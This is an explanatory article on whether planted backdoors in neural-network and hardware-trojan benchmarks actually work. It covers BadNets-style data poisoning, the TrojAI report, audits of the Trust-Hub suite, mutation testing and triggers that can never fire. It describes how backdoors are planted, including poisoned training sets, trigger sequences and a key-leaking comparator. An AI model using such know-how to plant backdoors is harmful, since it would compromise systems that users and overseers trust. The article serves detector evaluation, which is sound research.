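# Do planted backdoors work? The validity of benchmarks for detecting trojans in neural networks and hardware

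## Why detectors are tested on planted defects

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden function that someone has deliberately built into a system. The system behaves normally in use and in testing until a particular input or internal condition occurs, and then it does something harmful. Researchers study backdoors in neural networks, where the hidden function lies in the numerical weights learned in training, and in computer chips, where it usually consists of a few extra logic gates. They have proposed many detectors, which typically take in a model or circuit and return a score for how suspicious it is.

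Testing a detector requires specimens already known to be clean or backdoored, and researchers nearly always make these themselves. They insert a backdoor, called a planted defect, into a sound model or circuit, called the host. They then mix the altered specimens with clean ones and count how many the detector classifies correctly. The mixed collection is called a benchmark.

Any fault in how the defects are planted also distorts the detectors' scores. If an inserted backdoor never does anything, a detector that flags it has found something other than a backdoor, and one that doesn't flag it is marked wrong even though it made no mistake.

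### A road sign and a cipher chip

In an early neural-network example, *BadNets* (2017) describes three backdoored networks that read American road signs. On clean pictures, their average accuracy was comparable to that of an untouched network, so a buyer who ran the usual validation would not have noticed the backdoor. All three misclassified more than 90% of stop signs carrying the attackers' mark as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

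The Post-it note is the trigger, the input or internal condition that should activate the planted defect. The wrong label is the payload, the harmful behaviour that should follow. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on defences, gives figures for a version in which the note should make the network choose any wrong class. The training set consisted of 6,889 original images and a doctored copy of each, labelled with a randomly chosen wrong class. The ASR was 99.2%, and accuracy on clean test images was 85%. A network that misreads 15% of clean signs will misread some signs with notes on them even if it has no backdoor, so an ASR means little unless it is reported with the error rate on the same images without the trigger.

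*Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits* (Shakya, He and colleagues, 2017) defines a hardware trojan as a malicious and intentional change to an electronic circuit. The change might alter what the circuit does, wear it out early or leak information. For example, an attacker could add a comparator to a chip that encrypts data under a secret key. The comparator is a small circuit that checks each incoming 128-bit block against one fixed value and outputs a 1 only if every bit matches. That 1 closes a switch that puts the key on an output pin. For every other input, the chip encrypts correctly. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible blocks, so a tester who tried a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

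Actual benchmark entries are more elaborate than this. *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB* (Krieg, 2023) audits Trust-Hub, the standard public suite of hardware trojans. It describes one trojan that is specified to leak the key through a covert channel only after it receives four particular blocks in a fixed order.

The stage of the design process at which the comparator is added matters. Designers first describe a circuit's behaviour in code, at the register-transfer level (RTL). Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of connected gates, in a step called synthesis. Physical layout and manufacture follow. Synthesis also removes logic that has no effect. If the comparator's switch leads to an unconnected pin, the software may delete the switch, the comparator and everything between them, in which case a trojan that was present in the RTL will be missing from the chip.

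### Why not use real ones?

According to Krieg, nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack as of 2023, so the whole field worked from assumptions about what one would look like. That claim now needs some qualification.

In August 2024 the security firm Quarkslab published work on the FM11RF08S, a contactless access card chip that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020. The chip imitates the widely used MIFARE Classic card and includes countermeasures against every known attack that needs only the card. Teuwen's *MIFARE Classic* nevertheless presents several attacks on it. According to SecurityWeek, he could recover a card's keys in a few minutes if the owner had reused them across at least three sectors or three cards. He then found a hardware backdoor that accepted an unknown key, and he cracked that key.

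This mass-market product has a hidden function that responds to one secret input. Whether the function counts as a trojan depends on why it is there, since a secret key could be for a manufacturer's test access or for sabotage. An older case left the same question unresolved. Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip* reports that Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods claimed the "first real-world detection of a backdoor" in a microchip. Microsemi, the American company that made the chip, said it had been unable to confirm or deny the finding. Robert Graham of Errata Security, quoted in SecurityWeek, accepted that the backdoor existed but saw no evidence that anyone had put it there with bad intent.

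Takshashila's *A Survey of Chip Based Hardware Backdoors* (2024) still found a "striking lack of publicly confirmed real-world instances", and attributed it to how hard a well-made backdoor is to detect. In *Interdiction in Practice*, Swierczynski, Fyrbiak and colleagues (2015) proved that an attack is possible by inserting a trojan into a commercially available high-security USB drive, but this trojan was also planted by researchers. Krieg's remark could fairly be updated to say that shipped chips do contain hidden functions, but a publicly proven case of an attacker inserting a trojan into someone else's design still seems to be missing.

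Two or three agreed cases would be too few for a benchmark anyway. For neural networks, the more basic problem is that a model from a public repository has no label telling an evaluator whether it is clean. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research program, points out that many organisations get their models from outside suppliers and can see little or none of the training data. An evaluator who needs labelled models therefore has to plant the trojans.

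Researchers only later began to share the trojans they planted. Shakya and colleagues, who helped build the Trust-Hub benchmarks, complained that most research groups had tested their detectors on "home-grown" trojans, which might suit only one detection method. The groups also reported different measures, so nobody could compare their methods. A common suite addressed these problems, but any mistake in it would affect the results of everyone who used it.

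### Seeded bugs and the mutants that do nothing

Software engineers had been planting defects for decades before trojan benchmarks existed. A 1977 report for the US Air Force, *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, credits the idea to internal memoranda by Harlan Mills, who borrowed it from wildlife biology. Biologists estimate a fish population by catching some fish, tagging them, putting them back and counting the tagged fish in the next catch. Mills proposed adding known errors to a program and counting how many a debugger finds along with the genuine ones.

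The report works through an example. A program has 80 genuine bugs, though nobody knows the number, and someone adds 20 more. A debugger who cannot tell them apart finds 25 bugs, 6 of which turn out to be seeded. He has found 6/20 of the seeded bugs. If the genuine ones are equally easy to find, then his 25 are also 6/20 of the total:

total ≈ 25 × 20 / 6 ≈ 83, and 83 − 20 = 63 genuine bugs.

The true answer is 80. The estimate would have been 80 if 5 of the 25 bugs had been seeded, and 105 if 4 had been, so estimates from small samples are rough.

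A bigger worry is the assumption that seeded and genuine bugs are equally hard to find, which the report concedes may not match "the facts of life in computerland". If they aren't, the seeded bugs can distort the estimate even when the debugger does his job. Suppose the seeded bugs are easier, and he finds 12 of the 20 seeded ones but only 24 of the 80 genuine ones. The formula gives 40 genuine bugs, half the real number. Or suppose 5 of the 20 seeded bugs have no effect on the program, so running it can't reveal them, and he finds 40% of the rest, which is 6 seeded bugs and 32 genuine ones. The formula then gives about 107 genuine bugs instead of 80.

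A detector can find every randomly planted defect and still miss one that an attacker has chosen with care. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) tested a new detection method on a public set of electron-microscope images of four manufactured chips. The makers of the set had planted trojans by replacing a few standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a circuit, with other cells chosen at random. The method found all of these swaps. But in all four cell libraries the researchers also found pairs of cells that do opposite things and look the same, or nearly the same, in the images. They used such pairs to design a working backdoor in a processor core that the imaging could not reveal. They limit this claim to images of this type and quality.

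Seeded defects that have no effect also occur in a related technique, mutation testing. Just, Ernst and Fraser (2013) describe it as a way to measure a set of tests by how well they detect seeded defects. Each seeded defect produces a mutant, which is a copy of the program with one small change, such as a minus in place of a plus. A test "kills" a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original. An equivalent mutant is one that no test can kill, because it behaves the same as the original. For example, if a program computes A = B + C and then sets A = 0 on the next line, changing the plus to a minus doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

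Such cases are easy to make and hard to weed out. Baldwin and Sayward (1979), in *Heuristics for Determining Equivalence of Program Mutations*, prove that no general method can find them all. Suppose a program begins with a jump to routine P1 and contains another routine, P2, that never runs, and a permitted mutation redirects the jump to P2. The mutant is equivalent to the original exactly when P1 and P2 compute the same thing, and no procedure can decide that for every pair of routines. Baldwin and Sayward instead offer partial checks taken from compilers, which already replace programs with faster equivalents and delete code that has no effect. Synthesis does the same for circuits. Chips and networks with fixed input sizes are finite, so an exhaustive check is possible in principle, but it is impractical when there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs to try.

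*Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) cites a range of 4% to 39% for the share of mutants in real software that are equivalent. At those rates, a perfect set of tests would score between 96% and 61% if equivalent mutants were left in the count. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes a way to avoid this problem. Meta's engineers review new tests but never the mutants behind them. Each of those tests kills its mutant, which proves that the mutant is not equivalent. Similarly, a single input on which the specimen shows the stated payload and the host does not is enough to prove that planting a backdoor worked.

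A planted defect that passes this check is a functional insertion, meaning its trigger can occur and then causes the stated payload. An inert insertion is labelled "trojan" but never changes behaviour, which makes it this field's version of an equivalent mutant.

Some benchmark builders may want planted defects that are inert. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) argue that public benchmarks are too small and that releasing truly malicious designs is risky. They therefore insert trojan-like patterns into very large netlists without changing the circuit's function, and they report that current graph-learning detectors miss these patterns. If the function stays the same for every input, the patterns can show whether a detector recognises the statistical features of a trojan, but a miss is harder to interpret because the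 patterns add no harmful behaviour.

### From verdicts to scores

Inert insertions can raise or lower a detector's score, depending on how the detector works. Equivalent mutants can only lower a score, because a software test can kill a mutant only by making it misbehave. Many trojan detectors, however, never run the specimen. Reese and colleagues distinguish two main strategies for neural networks. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it on any inputs. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to an input that sets off the backdoor. On an inert insertion, trigger inversion has nothing to recover, but weight analysis may still flag the model because the extra training has shifted its weights. Such a shift is an insertion trace, a mark from the planting process that a detector can pick up whether or not the defect works. In a chip, the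 trace might be an odd cluster of gates.

Most papers report either recall, the share of trojaned specimens that the detector flags, or the false-positive rate, the share of clean specimens that it flags. A detector that flags 40 of 50 trojaned circuits and 5 of 50 clean ones has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Both numbers depend on the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the detector flags a specimen.

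The ROC-AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random trojaned specimen a higher score than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. If two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the trojaned model scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

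### Three conditions for a valid test

For these scores to mean what they claim, the planted defects have to work, the clean specimens have to be clean, and the entries have to be independent of one another. (Meeting all three still would not make the planted defects resemble the ones a real attacker would choose, as the cell swaps show.)

A chip trojan works if the attacker can activate the trigger, the payload then appears as specified, and both survive synthesis. Whether a neural network backdoor works is more a matter of degree. A backdoor with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99% clearly works, but someone has to decide whether one that causes misbehavior on only a third of triggered inputs also counts as working.

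Specimens labeled clean may still contain weaknesses or backdoors. Reese and colleagues found that models often pick up exploitable weaknesses without any tampering, which they call "natural" trojans. For example, a network trained on images of cows only on grass may come to rely on the grass, and an attacker can use that much as he would use a planted trigger. If a detector flags such a model, the result is scored as a false positive, though it is debatable whether the detector was wrong. In hardware, anyone who picked the FM11RF08S as an example of a clean commercial chip between 2020 and the summer of 2024 would have labeled a backdoored chip as clean.

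The size of a benchmark is informative only to the extent that its entries are independent. Suppose a builder makes thirty entries by putting the same comparator into the same cipher chip with a different trigger value each time, then adds ten trojans of ten other designs, for forty entries in total. Most of the thirty are padding, meaning entries that raise the count without adding an independent test. Inert insertions are also padding. A detector that recognises only the comparator gets a recall of 75%, while one that catches all ten of the other designs but misses the comparator gets 25%.

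## The audit of 83 hardware trojans in the Trust-Hub suite

Anyone can download the Trust-Hub suite from a public website. Slayback (2015), in *A Computer Scientist's Evaluation of Publically Available Hardware Trojan Benchmarks*, credits the collection to Hassan Salmani and Mohammad Tehranipoor and counts 92 trojans in it. Both men also co-wrote the 2017 paper by Shakya and colleagues. The builders wanted a common standard for comparing detectors, trojans of different sizes that standard manufacturing tests would miss, and examples from several stages of design. Their table lists 51 trojans in RTL, 25 in netlists and 12 in chip layouts. According to Krieg, the suite had 106 entries by 2023, in 17 circuit families that included cipher chips, microcontrollers, serial ports and a memory controller.

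In the suite's naming system, AES-T800 is trojan 8, in placement 0 and version 0, in a circuit that encrypts with the AES cipher. A revised version would be AES-T801. According to Shakya and colleagues, the documentation for each entry gives the trojan's effect, its location and, for RTL and netlists, the input that triggers it. Most entries also come with a test bench (a script that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit) written to set off the trojan. For netlists, Shakya and colleagues promise the exact triggering patterns. They also describe a separate procedure for generating new trojans, which checks that some test pattern sets each one off, because an adversary would never insert a trojan that can't fire.

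### A student tries to run half the suite

Slayback, a master's student in computer science at the Naval Postgraduate School, tried to synthesize, display and simulate 46 of the 92 entries in Vivado, Xilinx's chip-design program. Of these, 21 were trojans in the AES circuit, 4 were in a circuit for RSA, the public-key cipher, and 21 were in an RS232 serial port, which turns bytes into a stream of bits and back. Ten of the serial-port entries were RTL and eleven were netlists.

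Slayback had to repair 25 of the 46 before they would run properly. The ten RTL serial ports referred to a file in a folder on the builders' computer, so synthesis failed on any other machine until he changed the path. The four RSA circuits gave an undefined output because one line tested whether a counter was zero instead of nonzero. The eleven netlists used ready-made gates from a Synopsys library that Vivado doesn't include. He wrote a substitute library, and Vivado then synthesized the netlists without reporting an error, but deleted most of each circuit, including the whole trojan. He went back to simulating the netlists as supplied, but never managed to trigger any of the eleven trojans.

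In three other entries, AES-T500, AES-T600 and RS232-T200, the payload had no output, so Vivado either did not draw it or removed it. He made the payloads visible by adding outputs. AES-T500 is meant to drain a battery by flipping the bits of a register on every clock cycle. Flipping bits does use power, but nothing reads the register, so the synthesis software can delete it. The payload of RS232-T200 is a counter whose value is never used. Its trigger is also faulty, because it needs a different counter to reach 15 and that counter only runs from 0 to 8.

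Some of the AES trojans ran but did something other than what their documentation described:

- AES-T400, AES-T600 and AES-T1600 should wait for particular inputs, but they fire at every reset.
- AES-T300 should load an alternating pattern of ones and zeros into eight registers. The code has the pattern in quotation marks, so the software treats it as text and loads the character code for "0".
- AES-T600 leaks the key one bit at a time, and moves to the next bit when the top bit of a 128-bit counter turns to 1. The first move takes 2¹²⁷ clock cycles, or about 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion cycles a second, so an attacker would only ever get one bit.

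The documentation for the serial ports was also unreliable. Only five of the ten RTL entries described their trigger accurately. Two gave a wrong input sequence, and three didn't specify which signals had to take which values. None of the 21 serial-port entries had a test bench. For the eleven netlists, the documentation gave the probability that each trojan would activate, but not the values that would activate it. This is hard to reconcile with the exact trigger patterns that Shakya and colleagues promised. The builders may have added the patterns after 2015, but Krieg could not get the netlist trojans to work in 2023 either, and was still asking for a test bench that showed them working.

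Slayback recommended that future entries include a description of the clean circuit and either a copy of it or a pointer to its source. He wanted a full list of the register and input values that set off the trojan and, where the trigger is a counter, an indication of whether it counts clock cycles or completed operations. He also asked for a description of the payload, ideally with the output values to expect from a supplied test bench. He suggested putting the trigger and the payload in separate modules inside the altered circuit so that a newcomer could find them quickly.

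### AES-T800, step by step

Krieg wrote in 2023 that nobody had publicly documented the suite's limitations, and he does not cite Slayback's thesis. The two studies therefore look like independent checks of overlapping sets of circuits, done mostly with different software. Krieg covers more of the suite and works through one entry, AES-T800, in full.

AES-T800 is the key-leaking trojan mentioned earlier, which should wait for four 128-bit blocks in a fixed order. In hexadecimal, the blocks are:

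1. 3243f6a8 885a308d 313198a2 e0370734
2. 00112233 44556677 8899aabb ccddeeff
3. 0
4. 1

The first two are example inputs from the published AES standard. (AES-T700, which shares its payload with AES-T800, fires on the second block alone, so a tester who ran the standard's own example would set it off.)

The trigger tracks the sequence with four one-bit flags. The first block sets the first flag, the second block sets the second flag only if the first is already set, and so on. Other blocks can arrive in between without changing the flags. Once all four flags are set, the trigger signal changes from 0 to 1.

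Krieg first simulated the RTL code with the supplied test bench, adding only two lines to save the results. The trigger signal went to 1 after the fourth block, as specified. He then synthesized the circuit and ran the test again. This time the signal went to 1 as soon as the reset ended, without the sequence, and seemed to stay there.

The cause is the kind of memory that stores the flags in the synthesized circuit. A flip-flop changes value only at a tick of the clock. A latch lets new values through for as long as its enabling signal is on, which makes its timing harder to predict. To get flip-flops, a designer has to write code that updates on the clock. The code for the flags in AES-T800 updates whenever the input or the reset signal changes, and it doesn't specify the flags' values for most inputs. The synthesis standard for Verilog, the language the code is written in, requires tools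 to infer a latch in that situation, and the log from Krieg's run shows four of them. The rest of the circuit runs on the clock, and verification engineers routinely search such designs for latches because they often point to a bug, so the trojan's trigger is easy to notice as well as broken.

The payload combines the lowest byte of the key with a pseudorandom sequence and sends the result to an output called Capacitance, which the original circuit doesn't have. Slayback explains that each leaked bit goes out on eight parallel wires so that an attacker can pick it up by electrical measurement. He also noticed that the payload sends out key bits on every clock cycle, and that the trigger only starts the pseudorandom sequence. Before that, the payload mixes the key bits with a fixed pattern, so even the RTL version leaks from the start.

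For the leak to work, a buyer would also have to install a new top-level module and connect the extra output. Buyers who followed the original data sheet would do neither. If the output were left unconnected, synthesis could delete both the payload and the trigger. Krieg did not measure the leak because he thought it very unlikely that anyone would connect the output.

### Four properties

Krieg judged every entry against a particular kind of attack. A dishonest supplier or employee replaces a block of circuitry with a malicious version, and the buyer installs it without changing anything else. A trojan suited to that attack needs four properties:

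- **Correctness (C).** The trojan does what its specification says, and its code follows good design practice.
- **Maliciousness (M).** The specified behaviour harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, and the attacker can activate it deliberately.
- **Stealthiness (S).** The altered design adds no files, modules or ports that a buyer would notice. Its code resembles the original, and the payload is very unlikely to start by accident.
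- **Persistence (P).** The trojan survives synthesis and routine optimization.

An entry counts as effective (E) only if all four hold:

E = C ∧ M ∧ S ∧ P

For each entry, Krieg compared the specifications, files and top-level structure of the original and altered designs, simulated the behaviour and read the code. He synthesized most of the Verilog designs with the open-source program Yosys and simulated them before and after synthesis with Icarus Verilog. He used Vivado for one family so that the results would not all depend on one set of tools. He left out trojans that only alter physical properties, such as the width of a wire, and some netlists that resembled others in the study.

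Only three designs passed: BasicRSA-T100, memctrl-T100 and wb_conmax-T300. According to Slayback, the trojan in BasicRSA-T100 consists of only a comparator and a switch. When the input equals the hexadecimal value 44444444, the circuit outputs the exponent instead of the result of the calculation. If the circuit is decrypting or signing, that exponent is the private key.

Designs failed in several ways. Many of the AES trojans and all four in the PIC16F84 microcontroller worked in simulation but behaved differently after synthesis, as AES-T800 did. Many AES trojans also depended on an output port that nobody would connect. Most netlist designs had triggers that Krieg could not activate, and many of these triggers had an AND gate with both inputs wired to the same signal.

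Other failures concerned the trojans' effects or their triggers. AES-T2300 to AES-T2800 flip the last bit of the encrypted output, and he could not see what an attacker would gain from that. Most of their triggers depend on internal signals that should rarely change but changed several times in a handful of tests. Some triggers in other trojans were four-bit counters, which go through all their values in only 16 steps. RS232-T2100 to RS232-T2400 erase the received data as well as blocking the signal that announces it, although their specification mentions only the blocking. Slayback had found the same undocumented effect in RS232-T100.

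### Recounting the results

The headline figure is 3 out of 83, but the results table in Krieg's paper has only 82 rows. The families he chose to study also add up to 82 in his overview of the suite, so 83 is probably a slip. It barely affects the percentage, which goes from 3.6% to 3.7%. Counting the rows by family gives the following totals:

| Family | Designs | Correct | Malicious | Stealthy | Persistent | All four |
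|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 28 | 3 | 22 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| RS232 | 25 | 0 | 24 | 21 | 21 | 0 |
| MC8051 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| PIC16F84 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BasicRSA | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| wb_conmax | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| memctrl | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s35932, s38417, s38584, vga_lcd | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **82** | **8** | **75** | **34** | **46** | **3** |

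Correctness rules out most of the designs. Only 8 have it, and 30 fail on correctness alone. Dropping stealthiness, perhaps the most debatable requirement because a trojan can still work in a folder with a few extra files, would raise the number of effective designs only from three to five. The two additions are BasicRSA-T300 and BasicRSA-T400, which by Slayback's account start their payload at the second encryption, so almost any test would reach it. All 28 AES designs have extra files, modules or ports, but each also fails on another property. AES-T2200 comes closest to failing on the extras alone, since it is correct and malicious, and an unconnected port could explain both of its failures.

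The effect of an extra file on a detector depends on what the detector reads. In RTL code, a module named Trojan_Trigger is an obvious trace of insertion, as are the mixed tabs and spaces that Krieg found in AES-T800. If a detector receives only a list of connected gates, its input probably contains neither.

Correctness is also a broad category, covering faults in the host circuit as well as in the trojan. Krieg failed all ten of the older RTL serial ports (RS232-T100 to RS232-T901) because the original circuit was faulty and could not send data. He adds that the trojans in them work as intended, stay hidden and survive synthesis. For testing a detector, a working trojan in a faulty host is quite different from a trojan that synthesis has deleted.

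### How many change what the chip does?

Krieg asked whether each design would make a realistic attack. A benchmark user may only need to know whether the inserted circuit ever changes the hardware's behaviour, and the same table allows a rough estimate of that.

Of the 46 persistent designs, 22 are netlists. Krieg used a program called a SAT solver to search for inputs that would fire the netlist triggers, and in almost all cases found none. Excluding the netlists leaves 24 designs. RS232-T200 should also be excluded, because its trigger waits for a count that never occurs, and Slayback saw Vivado delete it. That leaves 23 of the 82 designs, or 28%.

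About 16 of the 23 designs are functional insertions on the definition used here, since they seem to do roughly what their specifications say. They are the three effective trojans; BasicRSA-T300 and T400; nine RTL serial-port designs; and AES-T2300 and T2400, which change the encrypted output even if no attacker would want them to. The other seven are doubtful because they survive synthesis but fail on correctness. In AES-T2500 to T2800, the real trigger is an external reset signal. The remaining three are in the MC8051 microcontroller, where synthesis produced latches.

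This estimate could be wrong in either direction. It would be too low if a few of the netlist triggers can fire. Krieg also writes that most of the MC8051 designs survive synthesis, but his table marks only three of the seven as persistent. The treatment of unconnected ports matters more. If an experimenter synthesizes an AES design with the supplied top-level module, the extra port counts as an output and the payload can stay. Krieg's own synthesized copy of AES-T800 still had a running payload, with the trigger stuck on. Twenty-two AES designs fail on persistence. Six of them would still have no effect, because they use the payloads of AES-T500 or AES-T600, which have no output. So up to 16 more AES designs might have an active payload in such an experiment, though in many of them it would run all the time or at the wrong moment.

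On the other hand, Krieg counted a trojan as persistent once it survived synthesis into generic gates, and he warns that it could still disappear when software fits the design to a particular chip. RS232-T400 is doubtful for another reason. Slayback describes its trigger as working, but the code he prints compares the yes-or-no result of one test with an eight-bit number, and under Verilog's rules the two could never be equal.

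Krieg and Slayback also disagree about whether the serial port itself works. Krieg reports that the original RTL circuit cannot send data. In Slayback's simulations it did. With the trojan in RS232-T600 active, the bytes 22 and 17 (in hexadecimal) went out as A2 and 97, as they should when a trojan sets the top bit. Slayback simulated the code before synthesis, and Krieg doesn't say at which stage he found the fault, so both could be right. The disagreement matters because six of the nine serial-port trojans in the estimate attack the sending half of the circuit. If that half never worked, it is hard to say what they change.

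A smaller conflict concerns BasicRSA-T100. Krieg lists it as usable without changes, but Slayback had to correct a line of code before any of the RSA circuits produced a defined output. Someone may have fixed the file in the eight years between the two studies, or the simulators may treat the line differently.

All these figures are for hardware. The trigger of AES-T800 does work in simulation, so a detector that reads the RTL code before synthesis is tested on a flawed but active trojan. A detector that works on the synthesized netlist receives a circuit that leaks all the time or has no trojan left in it. The same entry can therefore be a fair test of one method and a poor test of another, even though both papers would report a result on "AES-T800".

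Krieg's overview also shows which Trust-Hub families four published detection methods used. FANCI, which analyses a circuit without running it, and VIPR, which uses machine learning, used only netlist families. Apart from one design he did not study, these are the kind whose triggers he almost always failed to fire. VeriTrust used both RTL and netlist families, but none that contains an effective trojan. Only HaTCh, a formal detection framework, used the families of BasicRSA-T100 and wb_conmax-T300, and none of the four used memctrl. All four methods' results may still be sound, particularly where a method looks for suspicious structure and doesn't need the trojan to fire. But on Trust-Hub circuits, at least two of the methods have hardly been tested against trojans that anyone has shown to work.

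### Eight guidelines, and one disagreement

Krieg suggests that researchers may have to repeat some experiments on improved versions of the benchmarks. For anyone building new ones, he gives eight guidelines:

1. Keep to the stated threat model.
2. Don't add files, modules or ports that the buyer would notice.
3. Follow good design practice.
4. Keep the malicious code short and simple.
5. Make sure that optimization doesn't remove anything essential.
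6. Make sure that the design behaves the same before and after synthesis.
7. Supply test benches, so that others can verify the trojan.
8. Consider releasing some entries as black boxes, which may make tests more informative.

The seventh repeats a request of Slayback's, but the second conflicts with his advice. He found the AES trojans the easiest to work with, largely because most of them keep the trigger and the payload in separate files. Krieg marks all of those designs as not stealthy, partly because of the separate modules. A benchmark could be both stealthy and easy to study if it gave the detector a version with the trojan blended into the host and published an annotated version for people who want to check or study it. Shakya and colleagues already ask researchers not to use a trojan's documented location until they have run their detector.

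The last digit of each design's name is its version number, so a repaired design could be released as a new version. In Krieg's table, only one of the 82 designs, RS232-T901, has a last digit other than zero. According to Slayback, it differs from RS232-T900 only in the sequence of bytes that triggers the trojan.

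## Hardware triggers that can never fire

Most of the triggers in the Trust-Hub netlists came from software that chose their inputs automatically, and Krieg could fire almost none of them. Such software can easily produce a trigger that can never fire.

The software simulates the host on many inputs and records how often each internal wire, or net, carries a 1. A net that nearly always carries the same value is called rare, and the other value is its rare value. The software picks several rare nets and connects them to a small circuit that outputs 1 only when all of them take their rare values at once, so ordinary tests are unlikely to set off the trojan. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines a net as rare if it takes its rare value less than 10% of the time in small academic circuits, or less than 0.01% of the time in the mor1kx processor. A design with 1,000 rare nets has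 about 41 billion sets of four to choose from.

Rare nets in one circuit often depend on the same inputs, however, so two nets that can each take their rare value may be unable to do so at the same time. Gohil and colleagues call a set of rare nets compatible if some input pattern gives all of them their rare values at once. They warn that picking the rarest nets may produce an incompatible set. Simulation is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a trigger that fires once in a trillion inputs looks the same as one that never fires.

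### A dead trigger in four gates

Suppose a host has five inputs, a to e, and an internal signal s. Someone adds four gates:

- X = a AND b AND c
- Y = NOT (a OR d OR e)
- T = X AND Y
- out = s XOR T

T is the trigger, and the last gate is the payload, which flips s whenever T is 1. X is 1 only when a is 1, and Y is 1 only when a is 0, so T never fires and out always equals s. X and Y are each 1 for four of the 32 combinations of the five inputs, so software that treated them as independent would calculate that T fires once in 64 random inputs.

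If a sixth input, f, replaces a in the second line, T fires on one of the 64 input combinations, when a, b and c are 1 and d, e and f are 0. The dead and working circuits have the same four gates and differ in one connection. A detector that looks for suspicious clusters of gates could flag both, though only the working circuit can fire.

Synthesis software would probably detect the conflict in a circuit this small and delete the trojan. In a large netlist, the two paths from signal a may run through hundreds of gates, and routine optimisation doesn't search for every such conflict, so a dead trigger can survive synthesis.

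### Krieg's search with a SAT solver

A SAT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true, can find such conflicts without trying every input. For the toy circuit, the formula consists of the definitions of X, Y and T, plus the condition that T equals 1. T can be 1 only if X and Y are both 1, but X requires a to be 1 and Y requires it to be 0. The solver therefore reports that no solution exists, which proves that the trigger can never fire. For the version with f, it would return the input that fires the trigger, and anyone could replay that input in a simulator. On a large circuit, the solver may run out of time before establishing whether the trigger can fire.

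After his solver found almost no inputs that fire the triggers, Krieg concluded that they "simply were not triggerable". He names only one, wb_conmax-T100, a trojan in a circuit that carries data between parts of a chip. He doesn't give a solver result for each design, so the exact number of triggers that can never fire is unknown.

His results table lists wb_conmax-T100 as malicious, stealthy and persistent, and as failing only on correctness, even though his definition of maliciousness requires that the attacker can activate the trojan.

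The way the builders chose the nets probably increased the number of triggers that can never fire. According to Krieg, their software connected the triggers to "untestable redundant nets" in parts of the circuit with very little activity. A net is untestable if no test pattern can both set it to a given value and make the effect visible from outside. Choosing such nets hides a trojan from factory tests. But a net can be untestable either because other logic masks it or because it never takes that value. In the second case, a trigger that requires the value can never fire.

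In the netlists where Krieg found an AND gate with the same signal on both inputs, another signal, Tj_OUT2, feeds nothing. The builders probably meant the gate to combine the two signals. As wired, the gate passes its one signal on unchanged. This drops part of the trigger condition, which should make the trigger easier to satisfy, so the fault can't explain why the triggers never fired. Any gates that feed only Tj_OUT2 have no effect, although they still look like part of a trojan.

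### Three meanings of "triggerable"

In a paper on hardware trojans, "triggerable" may mean that some combination of values fires the trojan, that an attacker can produce that combination from outside, or that the payload then changes an output. Researchers use different tools to establish each of these claims.

A SAT solver can show that a combination of values that fires the trigger exists. For a circuit with memory, engineers often check a single clock cycle and let the solver set the contents of the flip-flops as well as the inputs. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the trigger can never fire, but if it finds one, the solution may require a state that the chip never enters. In RS232-T200, for example, the trigger requires a counter value of 15, which the counter never reaches, but the solver still finds a solution because it can set the counter's bits freely.

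To show that an attacker can fire the trigger, someone has to find a sequence of inputs that starts from reset and ends with the trigger at 1. A model checker, which analyses a circuit's behaviour over many clock cycles, can search for such a sequence and sometimes prove that none exists. If the builder already knows the sequence, a simulation is enough, provided the test bench drives only the input pins, not internal signals. Even then, the result applies only to an attacker who controls those pins. A module deep inside a chip gets its inputs from other modules, which may never send the right sequence.

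Automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) is the natural tool for checking the payload. Factories use it to find inputs that expose manufacturing faults, such as a wire stuck at 0. To expose that fault on the trigger wire T, an input has to set T to 1 and make some output differ from its value when T is 0. In the working version of the toy circuit, the single firing input does both. An input that exposes the fault therefore shows that the trigger can fire and that the payload reaches an output.

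ATPG can't confirm a payload like the battery drain in AES-T500, which isn't meant to change any output. It also often assumes full scan, meaning a tester can load any value into any flip-flop and read it back, so a pattern may start from a state the chip never enters in normal use.

### What three insertion tools check

*Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (Cruz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2022) presents MIMIC, a tool that learns from existing trojans. It computes 14 features for every net in the host, such as how often the net is 1 and how far it is from an output. Two classifiers trained on the existing trojans score the nets as possible trigger inputs and payload locations. A third model ranks complete candidate trojans by how closely they resemble the existing ones.

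Before that ranking, a commercial program for formal verification or automatic test pattern generation (ATPG) checks that each set of trigger nets can take the required values together. Cruz and colleagues warn that skipping this step would produce "dead" trojans. MIMIC also places the payload further along the circuit than any of the trigger nets, because a payload that fed back into its own trigger could form a loop.

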